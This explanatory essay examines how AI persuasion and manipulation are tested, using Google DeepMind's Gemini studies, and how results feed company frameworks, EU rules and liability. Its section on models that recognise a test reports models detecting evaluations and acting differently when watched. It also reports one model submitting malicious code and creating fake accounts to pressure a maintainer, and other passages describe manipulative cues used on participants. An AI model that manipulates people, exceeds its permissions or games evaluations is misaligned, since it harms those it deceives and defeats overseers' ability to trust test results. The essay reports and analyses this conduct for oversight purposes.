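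Better simulators may be possible. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated user that keeps an explicit record of its current beliefs and updates it after every message. It scored 81 for human-likeness, against 80 for a human reference and 64 for ordinary simulated users. But a simulator that matches people's reactions to today's chatbots could still fail with a new model that persuades people differently, and pre-release tests are meant to catch such models. Personalised simulations, such as those in *Ψ-Bench* (2026), are also limited by how accurately the underlying model represents the kind of person being simulated, such as a lonely pensioner.

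### The Google DeepMind study

Early trials with people were simple. In 2024 Anthropic had people rate their agreement with a claim before and after reading a short argument, and found that Claude 3 Opus's arguments were about as persuasive as human-written ones. The same year OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice on more than 3,800 Americans. Its spoken conversations shifted opinions about 65% as much as conversations with humans did, and the effect had almost disappeared a week later. Neither result is a good guide to current models, which are far more persuasive.

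Akbulut and colleagues built a more thorough test, running nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

Each participant first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance studies, participants said how they would divide an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. About a third of the participants then discussed the subject with a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. The researchers call this explicit steering. Another third talked to a version that also had a hidden goal, but the researchers didn't instruct it to use the cues and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Conversations in both groups lasted at least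 five exchanges.

The remaining participants read flip cards, which were also one-sided. In the finance studies, three cards praised one fund and three criticised the other. The comparison therefore shows how much more a conversation with the model influences people than biased written material does, but not how it compares with neutral advice or no advice.

The researchers then measured two kinds of belief change. A participant who initially disagreed counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. One who was neutral or already agreed counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, someone with 60% in the risky fund had to reach at least 80%.

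Participants could also act on their views by signing a petition, donating part of a bonus ($3 in the American version), asking to see a financial or health adviser, or giving up some of their bonus to try a food supplement. In the finance studies, they could stake an extra dollar on the portfolio they had chosen, knowing it might double or lose half its value. The funds, supplements and charities were all invented, as participants learned in a compulsory debriefing.

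The study reports its results as odds ratios. In finance, 327 of the 502 people who could flip did so after talking to the model with manipulative instructions, so the odds were 327 to 175, or 1.87. Among those who read the flip cards, 153 of 435 flipped, which gives odds of 0.54. The ratio of the two is 3.44. The shares who flipped were 65% and 35%, so people who talked to the model were just under twice as likely to flip, not 3.44 times as likely.

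In each cell of the table, the first number is for the model instructed to manipulate and the second is for the model given only a goal. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval excludes 1, the value at which the model and the cards do equally well.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46\* / 1.39\* | 4.76\* / 3.53\* | 1.04 / 0.73\* |
| Flipped belief | 2.10\* / 1.83\* | 3.44\* / 3.05\* | 1.42\* / 0.79 |
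| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34\* / 1.25\* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52\* / 1.38\* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model changed people's beliefs more than their behavior. In finance, 62% of those who talked to the manipulative version staked some of their extra dollar, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In health, the version given only a goal strengthened people's beliefs less than the cards did.

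### Why more manipulation did not mean more persuasion

In the public policy studies, the researchers used another model to check every reply for eight manipulative cues. The cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini 3 Pro had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it didn't. If the cues were scattered at random, 84% of five-exchange conversations with the instructions would contain at least one, compared with 37% of those without.

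The instruction more than tripled the number of replies with cues but hardly changed the outcomes. The odds ratio for donating was 1.25 in both versions, and across all three subjects, nine of the 12 comparisons between them showed no significant difference. This is why Akbulut and colleagues insist on measuring propensity and efficacy separately. They treat propensity as evidence of process harm and efficacy as a stand-in for outcome harm.

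Perhaps the model's ordinary arguments accounted for most of the persuasion, as they seem to have done in the political experiments described earlier. Some cues may also have backfired. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. But a chatbot may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, in which case the guilt didn't cause the failure. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign the cues the model uses with each person.

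Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind tested it and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a study with 610 British participants. The new model used manipulative cues more often, but the testers found no significant difference in how well the two models persuaded people. Whether a regulator judged the new model more dangerous would therefore have depended on whether they counted cues or measured persuasion.

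The study was too small to rule out a difference between the models. In total, 421 people talked to a chatbot. Even if that many had talked to each model, the sample-size formula given earlier implies that the study would reliably detect only differences of about 0.19 standard deviations or more. The 3-point shift in the savings example is 0.12 standard deviations. The testers measured people's views beforehand, which makes a study more sensitive, but they could still have missed a modest increase in persuasive power.

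The cue counts are uncertain too. The model that did the counting was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on hard ones. Those hard examples included no obviously innocent replies, so its accuracy in an ordinary conversation should be higher. On a few of them, its agreement with human experts was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts agreed even less with laypeople. Since the same model marked both sets of conversations, the gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably real, but a company fined for each cue would have good grounds to dispute many of them.

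### Whether results carry over to other subjects and people

King writes that the model was least effective at manipulating people about health. The odds ratios support this, but much of the difference comes from the flip cards. After talking to the manipulative version, 59% of eligible participants in the health studies strengthened their belief, compared with 49% in finance. The odds ratio for health was still far lower because the cards alone strengthened the belief of 58% of people in health and only 17% in finance.

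Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The health cards were written as reviews by other users, which may have been more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. The researchers also suggest that safety training made the model duller on health, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that topic. Both explanations may be partly right. A developer could still make the same model look safer by comparing it with more convincing cards, so a legal test would have to specify the comparison.

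Results also differed between countries. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed from each other in only five of 12. Participants in India were more likely to commit money or ask for advice about health, for example, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Because these comparisons pool people who used the chatbot with those who read the cards, they don't show how much of the difference was due to the model. Even so, the differences make an American trial a poor basis for approving a chatbot in India.

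People within a country differ as well. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a short lesson that taught people about language models by having them role-play training one. The lesson reduced by 42% the odds that an AI system would persuade them, though the result was barely statistically significant. If the lesson works, a model would score lower with people who understand AI than with the general public. Akbulut and colleagues recruited participants on crowd-working sites, whose users may well have more experience with chatbots than a typical 63-year-old saver.

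### Small stakes and short conversations

The most a participant in the American finance study could lose was 50 cents, and only in theory. No ethics board would let researchers talk someone out of $13,300. The trial could overstate the danger of a real app in one way and understate it in another, and nobody knows which error is larger. People may be careless with a dollar, which would make them easier to persuade than if their savings were at stake. But a real app can try again every day, and it may have information about the customer's fears and bank balance.

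Akbulut and colleagues reply that small losses can still indicate larger risks, partly because small harms to many people can add up to a large one. They also gave participants a financial reason to choose carefully. Their reply is persuasive for harms like the $8 overcharge, where the real loss is about as small as the experimental one, but weak for suicide, which an experiment cannot reproduce on a small, harmless scale. King concedes that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

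Another problem is that efficacy includes honest persuasion. A participant who moved money into the risky fund because the model explained long-term returns well counts the same as one who did so out of fear. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. They suggest that the model did so well in finance partly because conversation helped people engage with technical details, as a good adviser does. The version told not to deceive anyone had an odds ratio of 3.05 for flipped beliefs, close to the manipulative version's 3.44.

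In the fund study, neither fund was wrong for the participant, so the results can't distinguish good advice from bad. Testers could come closer to measuring harm by using questions with a right answer, as Liu and colleagues did in their quiz. For instance, testers could tell each participant to invest for a customer who needs the money in two years, then measure how often the model persuades people to choose the unsuitable fund.

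Akbulut and colleagues also list what they left out. They tested only single text conversations about policy, money and health. They did not test companionship, romance or mental health, messages closely tailored to vulnerable people, or effects that spread through groups. They also did not test how well the model could write propaganda or scam messages for someone else to send.

Other researchers have begun to fill some of these gaps. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability* found that language models could persuade people by voice as well as text, and on personalised as well as general subjects. Velez and colleagues' eight-week trial comes closest to testing a long relationship, but its chatbot was a general assistant that seldom raised the subject. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for studies that follow people over time in real settings.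 Such a study of companion chatbots would have to let participants grow attached to a chatbot over months and then have it exploit the attachment, which few ethics boards would approve.

Most research on groups has not used human participants. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tracks how one AI agent's influence spreads as it tries to change the beliefs of other agents. Simulated users reproduce individual changes of mind badly, so this is weak evidence about how a rumour would spread among voters. King says that Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video, images and agents next, and is looking for ethical ways to run tests on topics where people may be easier to influence, such as deeply held personal beliefs.

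### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts behaviour only if the model would behave the same way outside it, and many current models can detect when they are being tested. Anthropic's researchers examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview and concluded that it suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. AISI warns that such awareness may change a model's behaviour and make test results less reliable. Hiding the test is difficult. When AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment, the agent worked out the institute's name despite countermeasures.

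In a July 2026 incident, AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle and access to the internet. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. A persuasion test built around conversations with users would not have covered this kind of manipulation by false social pressure.

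When AISI (2026) investigated in October, it found that newer Claude models made such attacks less often but more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why the newer models behaved better. A lower score could result from better training or from a model's awareness that it is being tested. An improvement due to training should carry over to ordinary use, while one due to awareness could disappear on release.

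Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated replays of the incident and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe nothing is real, since it could make the same mistake about a real person. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has noticed the test.

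A model's ability to recognise a test affects some measures of persuasion more than others. In an efficacy trial, the model is instructed to persuade, so recognising the test matters only if it deliberately underperforms. Recognition is a bigger problem when measuring propensity, because a model could avoid appeals to guilt whenever a conversation looks like a test. Using human participants helps because their messages are genuine, but a nonexistent fund and a hidden goal in the instructions are still clues that the conversation is a test.

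Testers can remove some of these clues. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. Those scenarios involved AI research work, where the model deals mostly with files and code. For a sales chatbot, testers could start with real customers' conversations, with permission, and let the model continue them.

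### Changes after release

A test result applies to a particular version of a model with particular instructions, and both can change within days. Google DeepMind gave some outside testers an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, then checked that the final version wasn't materially more capable. It reassesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, which it judges partly from automated benchmarks. The benchmarks cover behaviour as well as skills like coding and reasoning. But making a model warmer and more flattering might also make it more manipulative without raising any score that would lead to a new trial.

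Other companies can also change a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means giving it further training for a particular purpose. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that this kind of training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. A company that downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it without telling the developer, and a test of the original model wouldn't show any resulting increase in persuasiveness.

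Tools and memory change what a model can do without retraining. With them, the savings app's chatbot could look up a customer's balance to see how much money she could move, and bring up the fear of depending on her children that she mentioned last month. Personalising arguments made little difference in the political experiments, but other research that Akbulut and colleagues cite found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. Neither result shows how persuasive a chatbot could be if it could draw on a year of what someone had confided in it.

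AISI has shown that AI agents' measured capability also changes when testers raise the limit on how much computation the agents may use. The savings company could have its chatbot draft 20 replies and send the one that a second model rates most likely to close the sale. A pre-release trial in which the model drafted only one reply per turn would miss any persuasive power this added.

Repeating the full trial after every change to a model would be impractical. Akbulut and colleagues needed an average of about 1,120 participants for each combination of subject and country, so covering their three subjects in all 27 EU countries would take about 91,000 people for every version of the model. Developers could instead run automated tests on each version and recruit people only when the scores change. But the automated tests mostly measure how often a model tries to manipulate, and a large change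 in how often Gemini 3 Pro tried had little effect on how many people it persuaded.

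## Turning a test result into a legal or company threshold

A trial like the one by Akbulut and colleagues can show that a model changes more minds than flip cards do, but nobody has a duty to act on that result until someone writes a rule that creates one.

A speed limit has all the parts that a threshold rule needs. The law defines a quantity (the car's speed) and a cut-off, gives the police the job of measuring, and sets a penalty. It also needs a check on evasion, because drivers slow down for cameras they can see.

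The quantity is harder to define for persuasion. An odds ratio of 3.6 can mean that a model persuades 66% of people when the comparison material persuades 35%, or 29% when the comparison material persuades 10%. A rule for the savings app would have to specify the comparison, the kind of customer and the chatbot's instructions. For customers who need their money within two years, the measure could be how many more choose the risky fund after talking to the chatbot than after reading a neutral leaflet.

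The developer can measure this most easily because it has the model and the staff, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. Lawmakers should decide what duty a result triggers before anyone runs the test. Otherwise, a developer with a bad score will argue about what the score means. A product can also behave differently during a test. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Some language models already recognise tests without being programmed to. European regulators now also test cars on the road, and the equivalent here would be to rerun the trial on the chatbot that customers use.

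### What a failed test justifies

A precaution costs money whether or not the model is dangerous, but it prevents harm only if the model is. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss that the precaution would then avoid, and C the cost of the precaution. Taking it is worthwhile when

p × L > C

or, dividing both sides by L, when p is greater than C/L. A cheap precaution can therefore be worth taking at a probability that wouldn't justify an expensive one.

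Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and a persuasion test flags 80% of the dangerous models (its sensitivity) and 20% of the safe ones (its false-positive rate). Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 180 of the 900 safe ones. So it flags 260 models, and about 31% of them are dangerous. Of the 740 it doesn't flag, 20 are dangerous, or about 3%.

The right threshold depends on the duty, as two examples show, again with invented figures. Disclosing a model's commercial instructions and monitoring its conversations costs $1 million and would avoid $20 million of harm if the model is dangerous, so it is worth doing when the chance of danger is above 5%. Delaying release while the developer retrains the model costs $30 million, including the benefits that users miss, and would avoid $60 million of harm, so it is worth doing only above 50%. A model that fails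 the test falls between these thresholds and should face disclosure and monitoring but not delay. A model that passes falls below both and should face neither duty.

A trial produces a score, so the regulator can also choose the cut-off. A lower cut-off flags more of the dangerous models but also more of the safe ones. The table shows three possible cut-offs for the same 1,000 models.

| Cut-off | Dangerous models flagged (of 100) | Safe models flagged (of 900) | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Net gain from monitoring flagged models | Net gain from delaying them |
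|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 45 | 53% | $905 million | $150 million |
| Middle | 80 | 180 | 31% | $1,340 million | −$3,000 million |
| Low | 95 | 360 | 21% | $1,445 million | −$7,950 million |

The low cut-off works best for monitoring, because a false alarm wastes only $1 million while a missed model costs $20 million. Delay is worthwhile only with the high cut-off.

Even a test that is often wrong can pay for itself. Without a test, the best policy would be to monitor all 1,000 models, since a 10% chance of danger is above 5%. The net gain would be $1,000 million. Using the test with the middle cut-off raises that gain by $340 million, so the test is worth up to $340,000 per model.

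A second test can help justify delay. If a model fails two tests with these error rates, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 64%. But that assumes the tests' errors are independent, and two trials that recruit the same crowd workers and use the same flip cards will tend to produce the same errors.

The starting guess that one in ten models is dangerous matters just as much, and nobody knows the real figure. If only one in 100 is dangerous, a model that fails the test has about a 4% chance of being dangerous, and even monitoring it isn't worth the cost.

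### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind has a company threshold for manipulation, announced in September 2025 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). It published version 3.1 of the rules, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), in April 2026.

The main threshold is the critical capability level. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in extra harm "at severe scale". The alert threshold is slightly lower, to give warning that a model may reach the critical level before the company's next full assessment.

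When a model crosses the alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the model reaches the critical level, the company must write a safety case, a checkable argument that its precautions have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must then approve general release. The precautions can include training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations, verifying users and suspending accounts. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind adds that it also takes precautions when it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, which is sensible when a test is uncertain.

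The framework has no numerical cut-off for manipulation. Google DeepMind doesn't specify how many people a model would have to influence, or how much harm counts as severe. The company can also respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. This can be reasonable when the original threshold triggers alerts too early. But outsiders who have never seen the original number can't tell whether the company has corrected a badly set threshold or just disabled the warning.

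The company calls the manipulation level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially, because research on severe manipulation is at an early stage. In version 3.1 it also introduced tracked capability levels, which call for proportionate precautions where the possible harm is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and another covers a model's stealth and situational awareness, but none covers manipulation. By the reasoning above, manipulation is a good candidate for one, because disclosure and monitoring impose a small enough burden to be justified even when the probability of danger is low.

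Google DeepMind recommends fairly modest security against theft for a model at the critical level. The standard, "Security Level 2+", starts from the second of five levels devised by the research organisation RAND and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. The company argues that stricter security wouldn't be worth it if it seriously slowed innovation, because harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and society has ways to defend itself against large-scale manipulation. Both reasons depend on somebody noticing the manipulation, so they are more convincing for mass propaganda, which journalists and rival campaigns can answer, than for private conversations about savings.

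The framework also treats manipulation only as misuse. If a model learned in training to flatter lonely users into dependence, and nobody was exploiting that ability, the manipulation level wouldn't obviously apply.

### How the Gemini models were assessed

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind based its decision mainly on efficacy, because the critical level concerns what someone could achieve by misusing the model. The company didn't count the model's increased use of manipulative cues as a step towards the threshold, but promised to keep monitoring it and to explore further precautions.

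Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's highest odds ratio for belief change was 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. Judging a model by its highest ratio is cautious, since chance alone will push one of several measures up. The company reported that the model was below the alert threshold but didn't disclose the threshold, so readers can't tell how close the model came to it.

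The company's reporting has since become much more detailed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has about 15 pages on manipulation, with sections on threat models, the critical level and independent outside testing. Its chapter on the effectiveness of misuse safeguards has sections on cyber attacks and CBRN weapons, but none on manipulation.

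### OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion

Persuasion was one of four risk categories in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, and the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for it in 2024. A high rating would have blocked release until safeguards reduced the risk. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, in the second version of the framework (*Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

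- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

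OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't meet its criteria, but didn't explain which ones it fails. Severity is the most obvious obstacle. The $80 million overcharge would have to happen 2,500 times to cost $200 billion, and a measure based on deaths and dollars doesn't capture the harm of a distorted referendum. The last criterion resembles Google DeepMind's point about slow harm, since a country can't easily rerun a referendum even if voters later change their minds back.

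OpenAI replaced the threshold with rules of conduct and checks after release. Its rules for how models should behave forbid using its products to manipulate political views, and its usage policies ban political campaigning and lobbying. The company investigates influence operations, studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being, and supports technical standards and state laws for tracing where content came from. Persuasion isn't among its "research categories", the risks it considers worth studying but not ready to track. These substitutes mostly concern politics and would do little to protect the savings customer.

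Fortune reported the reactions at the time. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology and human rights, objected that persuasion can be extremely dangerous for children and for people who know little about AI. An anonymous safety researcher thought it was reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service. He said the risk is vaguer than that of weapons or cyber attacks and hard to test before release.

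The researcher was partly right. Trials since then have shown that developers can measure persuasion before release, but not that they can measure the harm it will do. Under the decision rule, a weak test can still trigger duties, but only light ones. The episode also shows that a voluntary threshold guarantees little, since OpenAI could abolish this one by publishing a new document.

Other developers disagree about whether to include manipulation. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be risky but considered the capability too poorly understood to include. The policy's thresholds covered weapons and automated AI research. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI does assess manipulation, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) groups it with CBRN weapons and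 cybersecurity as a capability with both good and bad uses.

### The EU's code of practice

European law has since limited how much of this developers can decide for themselves. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Its signatories must always assess four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

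OpenAI signed the code, so it has to assess manipulation for the EU even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework. Anthropic and Google also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these duties, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic have published separate frameworks for complying with the EU rules and with Californian law, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI. A company framework hosted by the AI evaluation group METR (2025) uses the same four risks as its primary categories.

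The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The definition emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. One savings app would be too small to meet the definition, but a model's ability to power thousands of such apps could meet it.

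Before releasing a model, a signatory must work out how it could cause this harm, test it with state-of-the-art methods, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The signatory must also have defined measurable risk tiers and left a safety margin. It may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable, and it must send its results and reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe or the company looks for qualified testers and can't find any.

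The code lets each company choose its own tiers, so it doesn't set the missing number either. But it requires tiers to be measurable, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure "systematically and substantially". The AI Office could reasonably ask Google for a figure. The office may already have one, because companies can send it more detail than they publish.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these developers since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also apply to Meta, which has to show that it complies in some other way. Because the fines are for breaking the Act rather than the code, the Commission would still have to show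 that a company with no usable threshold for manipulation had failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

### California and New York

The American laws on frontier models barely reach manipulation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. But the law is about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property losses. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

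Manipulation could qualify through the second of these, because the listed crimes include theft by false pretences. A model that defrauded people of more than $1 billion without human direction could count. The savings app would not, because the losses it causes are far too small and the company is directing it. A chatbot that secretly took sides in a referendum would not count either. The law requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, but it has no equivalent requirement for a model that deceives customers.

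New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, so it has much the same gap.

SB 53 might still matter indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Google doesn't appear to have a separate compliance framework, so its manipulation level is in the same document as its commitments on weapons. California's attorney general could argue that Google must follow the whole document. Google could reply that the law covers only the parts about catastrophic risk, which seems the more natural reading.

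### Capability, arbitrary lines and self-grading

One objection to all these thresholds is that a persuasive chatbot can be harmless, like the one that talked people out of conspiracy theories. How much this matters depends on what a company must do once a model crosses the threshold. Monitoring that chatbot would waste a little money, while delaying its release would leave people with false beliefs for longer.

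A threshold defined by how persuasive a model is can be measured, but it also covers harmless models. Google DeepMind avoids part of this problem by including severe harm in the definition of its critical level, which helps the level cover the right models. But the level is harder to test and relies on judgment, because nobody can stage severe harm to see whether it happens.

Critics can also call any particular cut-off arbitrary. Speed limits are arbitrary too, and people tolerate them partly because the fine for going slightly too fast is small. If a $30 million delay depended on one score, developers would try hard to finish just below the cut-off, so duties should increase in steps. A developer could also keep repeating the trial until the model passed. A model with an 80% chance of failing each trial has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five. Developers should therefore have to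 register every trial in advance and report them all. OpenAI already sets pass marks in advance for its automated tests in the areas it tracks.

More fundamentally, nobody knows how much harm an odds ratio of 3.6 represents, so nobody can calculate L, and any cut-off is partly a guess. That is tolerable for an inexpensive duty that regulators can revise, but it is a poor basis for keeping a model off the market.

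The third objection is that developers grade themselves. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for not explaining who can block a release, when it will involve outside experts, or what happens when internal teams disagree. OpenAI is clearer about the process, but everyone involved is inside the company: a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

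Both companies may also relax their precautions if a competitor has released an equally capable model with weak safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the competitor, but Google DeepMind makes no similar promise.

Outsiders can check some of this without a developer's help. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research group FAR.AI, measures how often models try to persuade people of harmful or extreme positions. In August 2025, four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, almost always tried to persuade on controversial and conspiratorial topics. Later GPT and Claude models improved, while Gemini got worse. A threshold based on efficacy wouldn't capture that change, because the study measured how often models tried to persuade, not whether they succeeded.

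Hiring outside testers isn't enough if the developer chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) examines a similar arrangement for factory pollution in Gujarat, India. Auditors hired by the factories tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, even when the real figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. An AI regulator could copy this fairly directly by charging developers a fee and assigning the testers itself.

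### Triggers that need no persuasion test

Lawmakers can also base duties on facts that are easier to establish than persuasiveness. The main candidates are the computing power used to train a model, the number of people who use it, and what they use it for.

| Trigger | Known before release? | Would it cover the savings app? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Only the underlying model | Predicts persuasiveness poorly |
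| Number of users | No | Only if the app became very large | Applies after many people have used it |
| Type of use | Usually | Yes, if the list includes financial advice | Misses misuse of general-purpose chatbots |
| Persuasion test | Yes | Yes, if testers use its real instructions | Uncertain link to harm |

A compute threshold is the easiest to administer. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can pose systemic risks, and a developer knows roughly how much compute its model will use before training starts. But extra training aimed at persuasion takes little compute, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that it could make a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers must run persuasion tests, but it is a poor substitute for testing.

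User numbers are a better guide to the total damage a chatbot could do, since an $8 overcharge does much more harm across 10 million users than across 10,000. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But a company can't reach that figure before release, and a small companion app could seriously harm a few thousand lonely people without coming close to it.

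Duties based on type of use can apply from the first day and fall on the company that writes the chatbot's instructions. The AI Act classes systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, though lawmakers have postponed the resulting duties until December 2027. A similar category could cover chatbots that recommend financial products that earn their operators more. It wouldn't cover a fraudster using a general-purpose chatbot, and companies would have a reason to describe sales tools as customer support.

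Knowing the type of use also makes a persuasion test more informative, because it changes the starting probability of danger. Suppose 30% of chatbots whose operators profit from steering customers are dangerous. With the same error rates as before, a failed test means a 63% chance of danger, which is enough to justify delaying release. A pass leaves a 10% chance, so even those that pass should be monitored. If only 1% of recipe chatbots are dangerous, neither result would justify monitoring or a delayed release, and the regulator could leave them untested.

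## Using pre-release duties and liability together

A test result that triggers a duty before release can also help a customer who sues afterwards. This is one of the better reasons to use safety regulation and liability together. In Shavell's worked example, using both saved at most eight cents per party compared with using only the better one, but that example treats q, the probability of suit, as fixed. Regulation can raise q because a duty to disclose sales instructions helps victims notice the manipulation, and a duty to keep logs helps them prove what the chatbot told them.

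Lawsuits also help regulators. Claimants' lawyers can make a company hand over documents about a failure that no tester thought to look for, and a company that fears being sued has a reason to do more than the rules require.

### One chatbot from test to retest

Suppose the savings company has to run a trial before releasing its chatbot. It asks 600 people to invest for a customer who needs the money in two years. Half read a neutral leaflet, and 20% of them choose the risky fund. The other half talk to the chatbot, using its real instructions, and 50% choose the fund. When the company deletes the instruction to favour the fund and repeats the trial, 22% of the chatbot group choose it.

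The company releases the version without the instruction. It tells customers that it earns more from the risky fund, keeps a log of every conversation, and compares each month's sales with what the trial predicted.

Six months later revenue is down, and a manager puts the instruction back. Sales of the risky fund jump, but nobody reports it. Then a customer complains that the chatbot gave her a false deadline. The regulator searches the logs, finds the same deadline in 4,000 conversations, and makes the company write to all 4,000 customers, who sue as a group. Afterwards the regulator adds false deadlines to the test and requires a new test whenever a company changes its sales instructions.

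A manager restored the instruction six months after the trial, so the trial couldn't have caught it. The customer also couldn't have found the other 3,999 people by herself.

### What a test result proves in court

The trial would help these customers prove most of their case. The company can hardly argue that it didn't foresee the losses, because it measured the effect itself. The trial is also good evidence of general causation, since the company assigned people to the chatbot or the leaflet at random.

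It also shows that a safer design was available. Proving this often takes an expert and a prototype, but here the safer design is the same chatbot with one instruction removed. Some bills would make this evidence essential. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 712* (2026), as introduced, someone alleging a design defect would have to prove that a practical alternative existed and would not have significantly impaired the product's intended use. The savings company might argue that the chatbot's intended use was to sell the risky fund.

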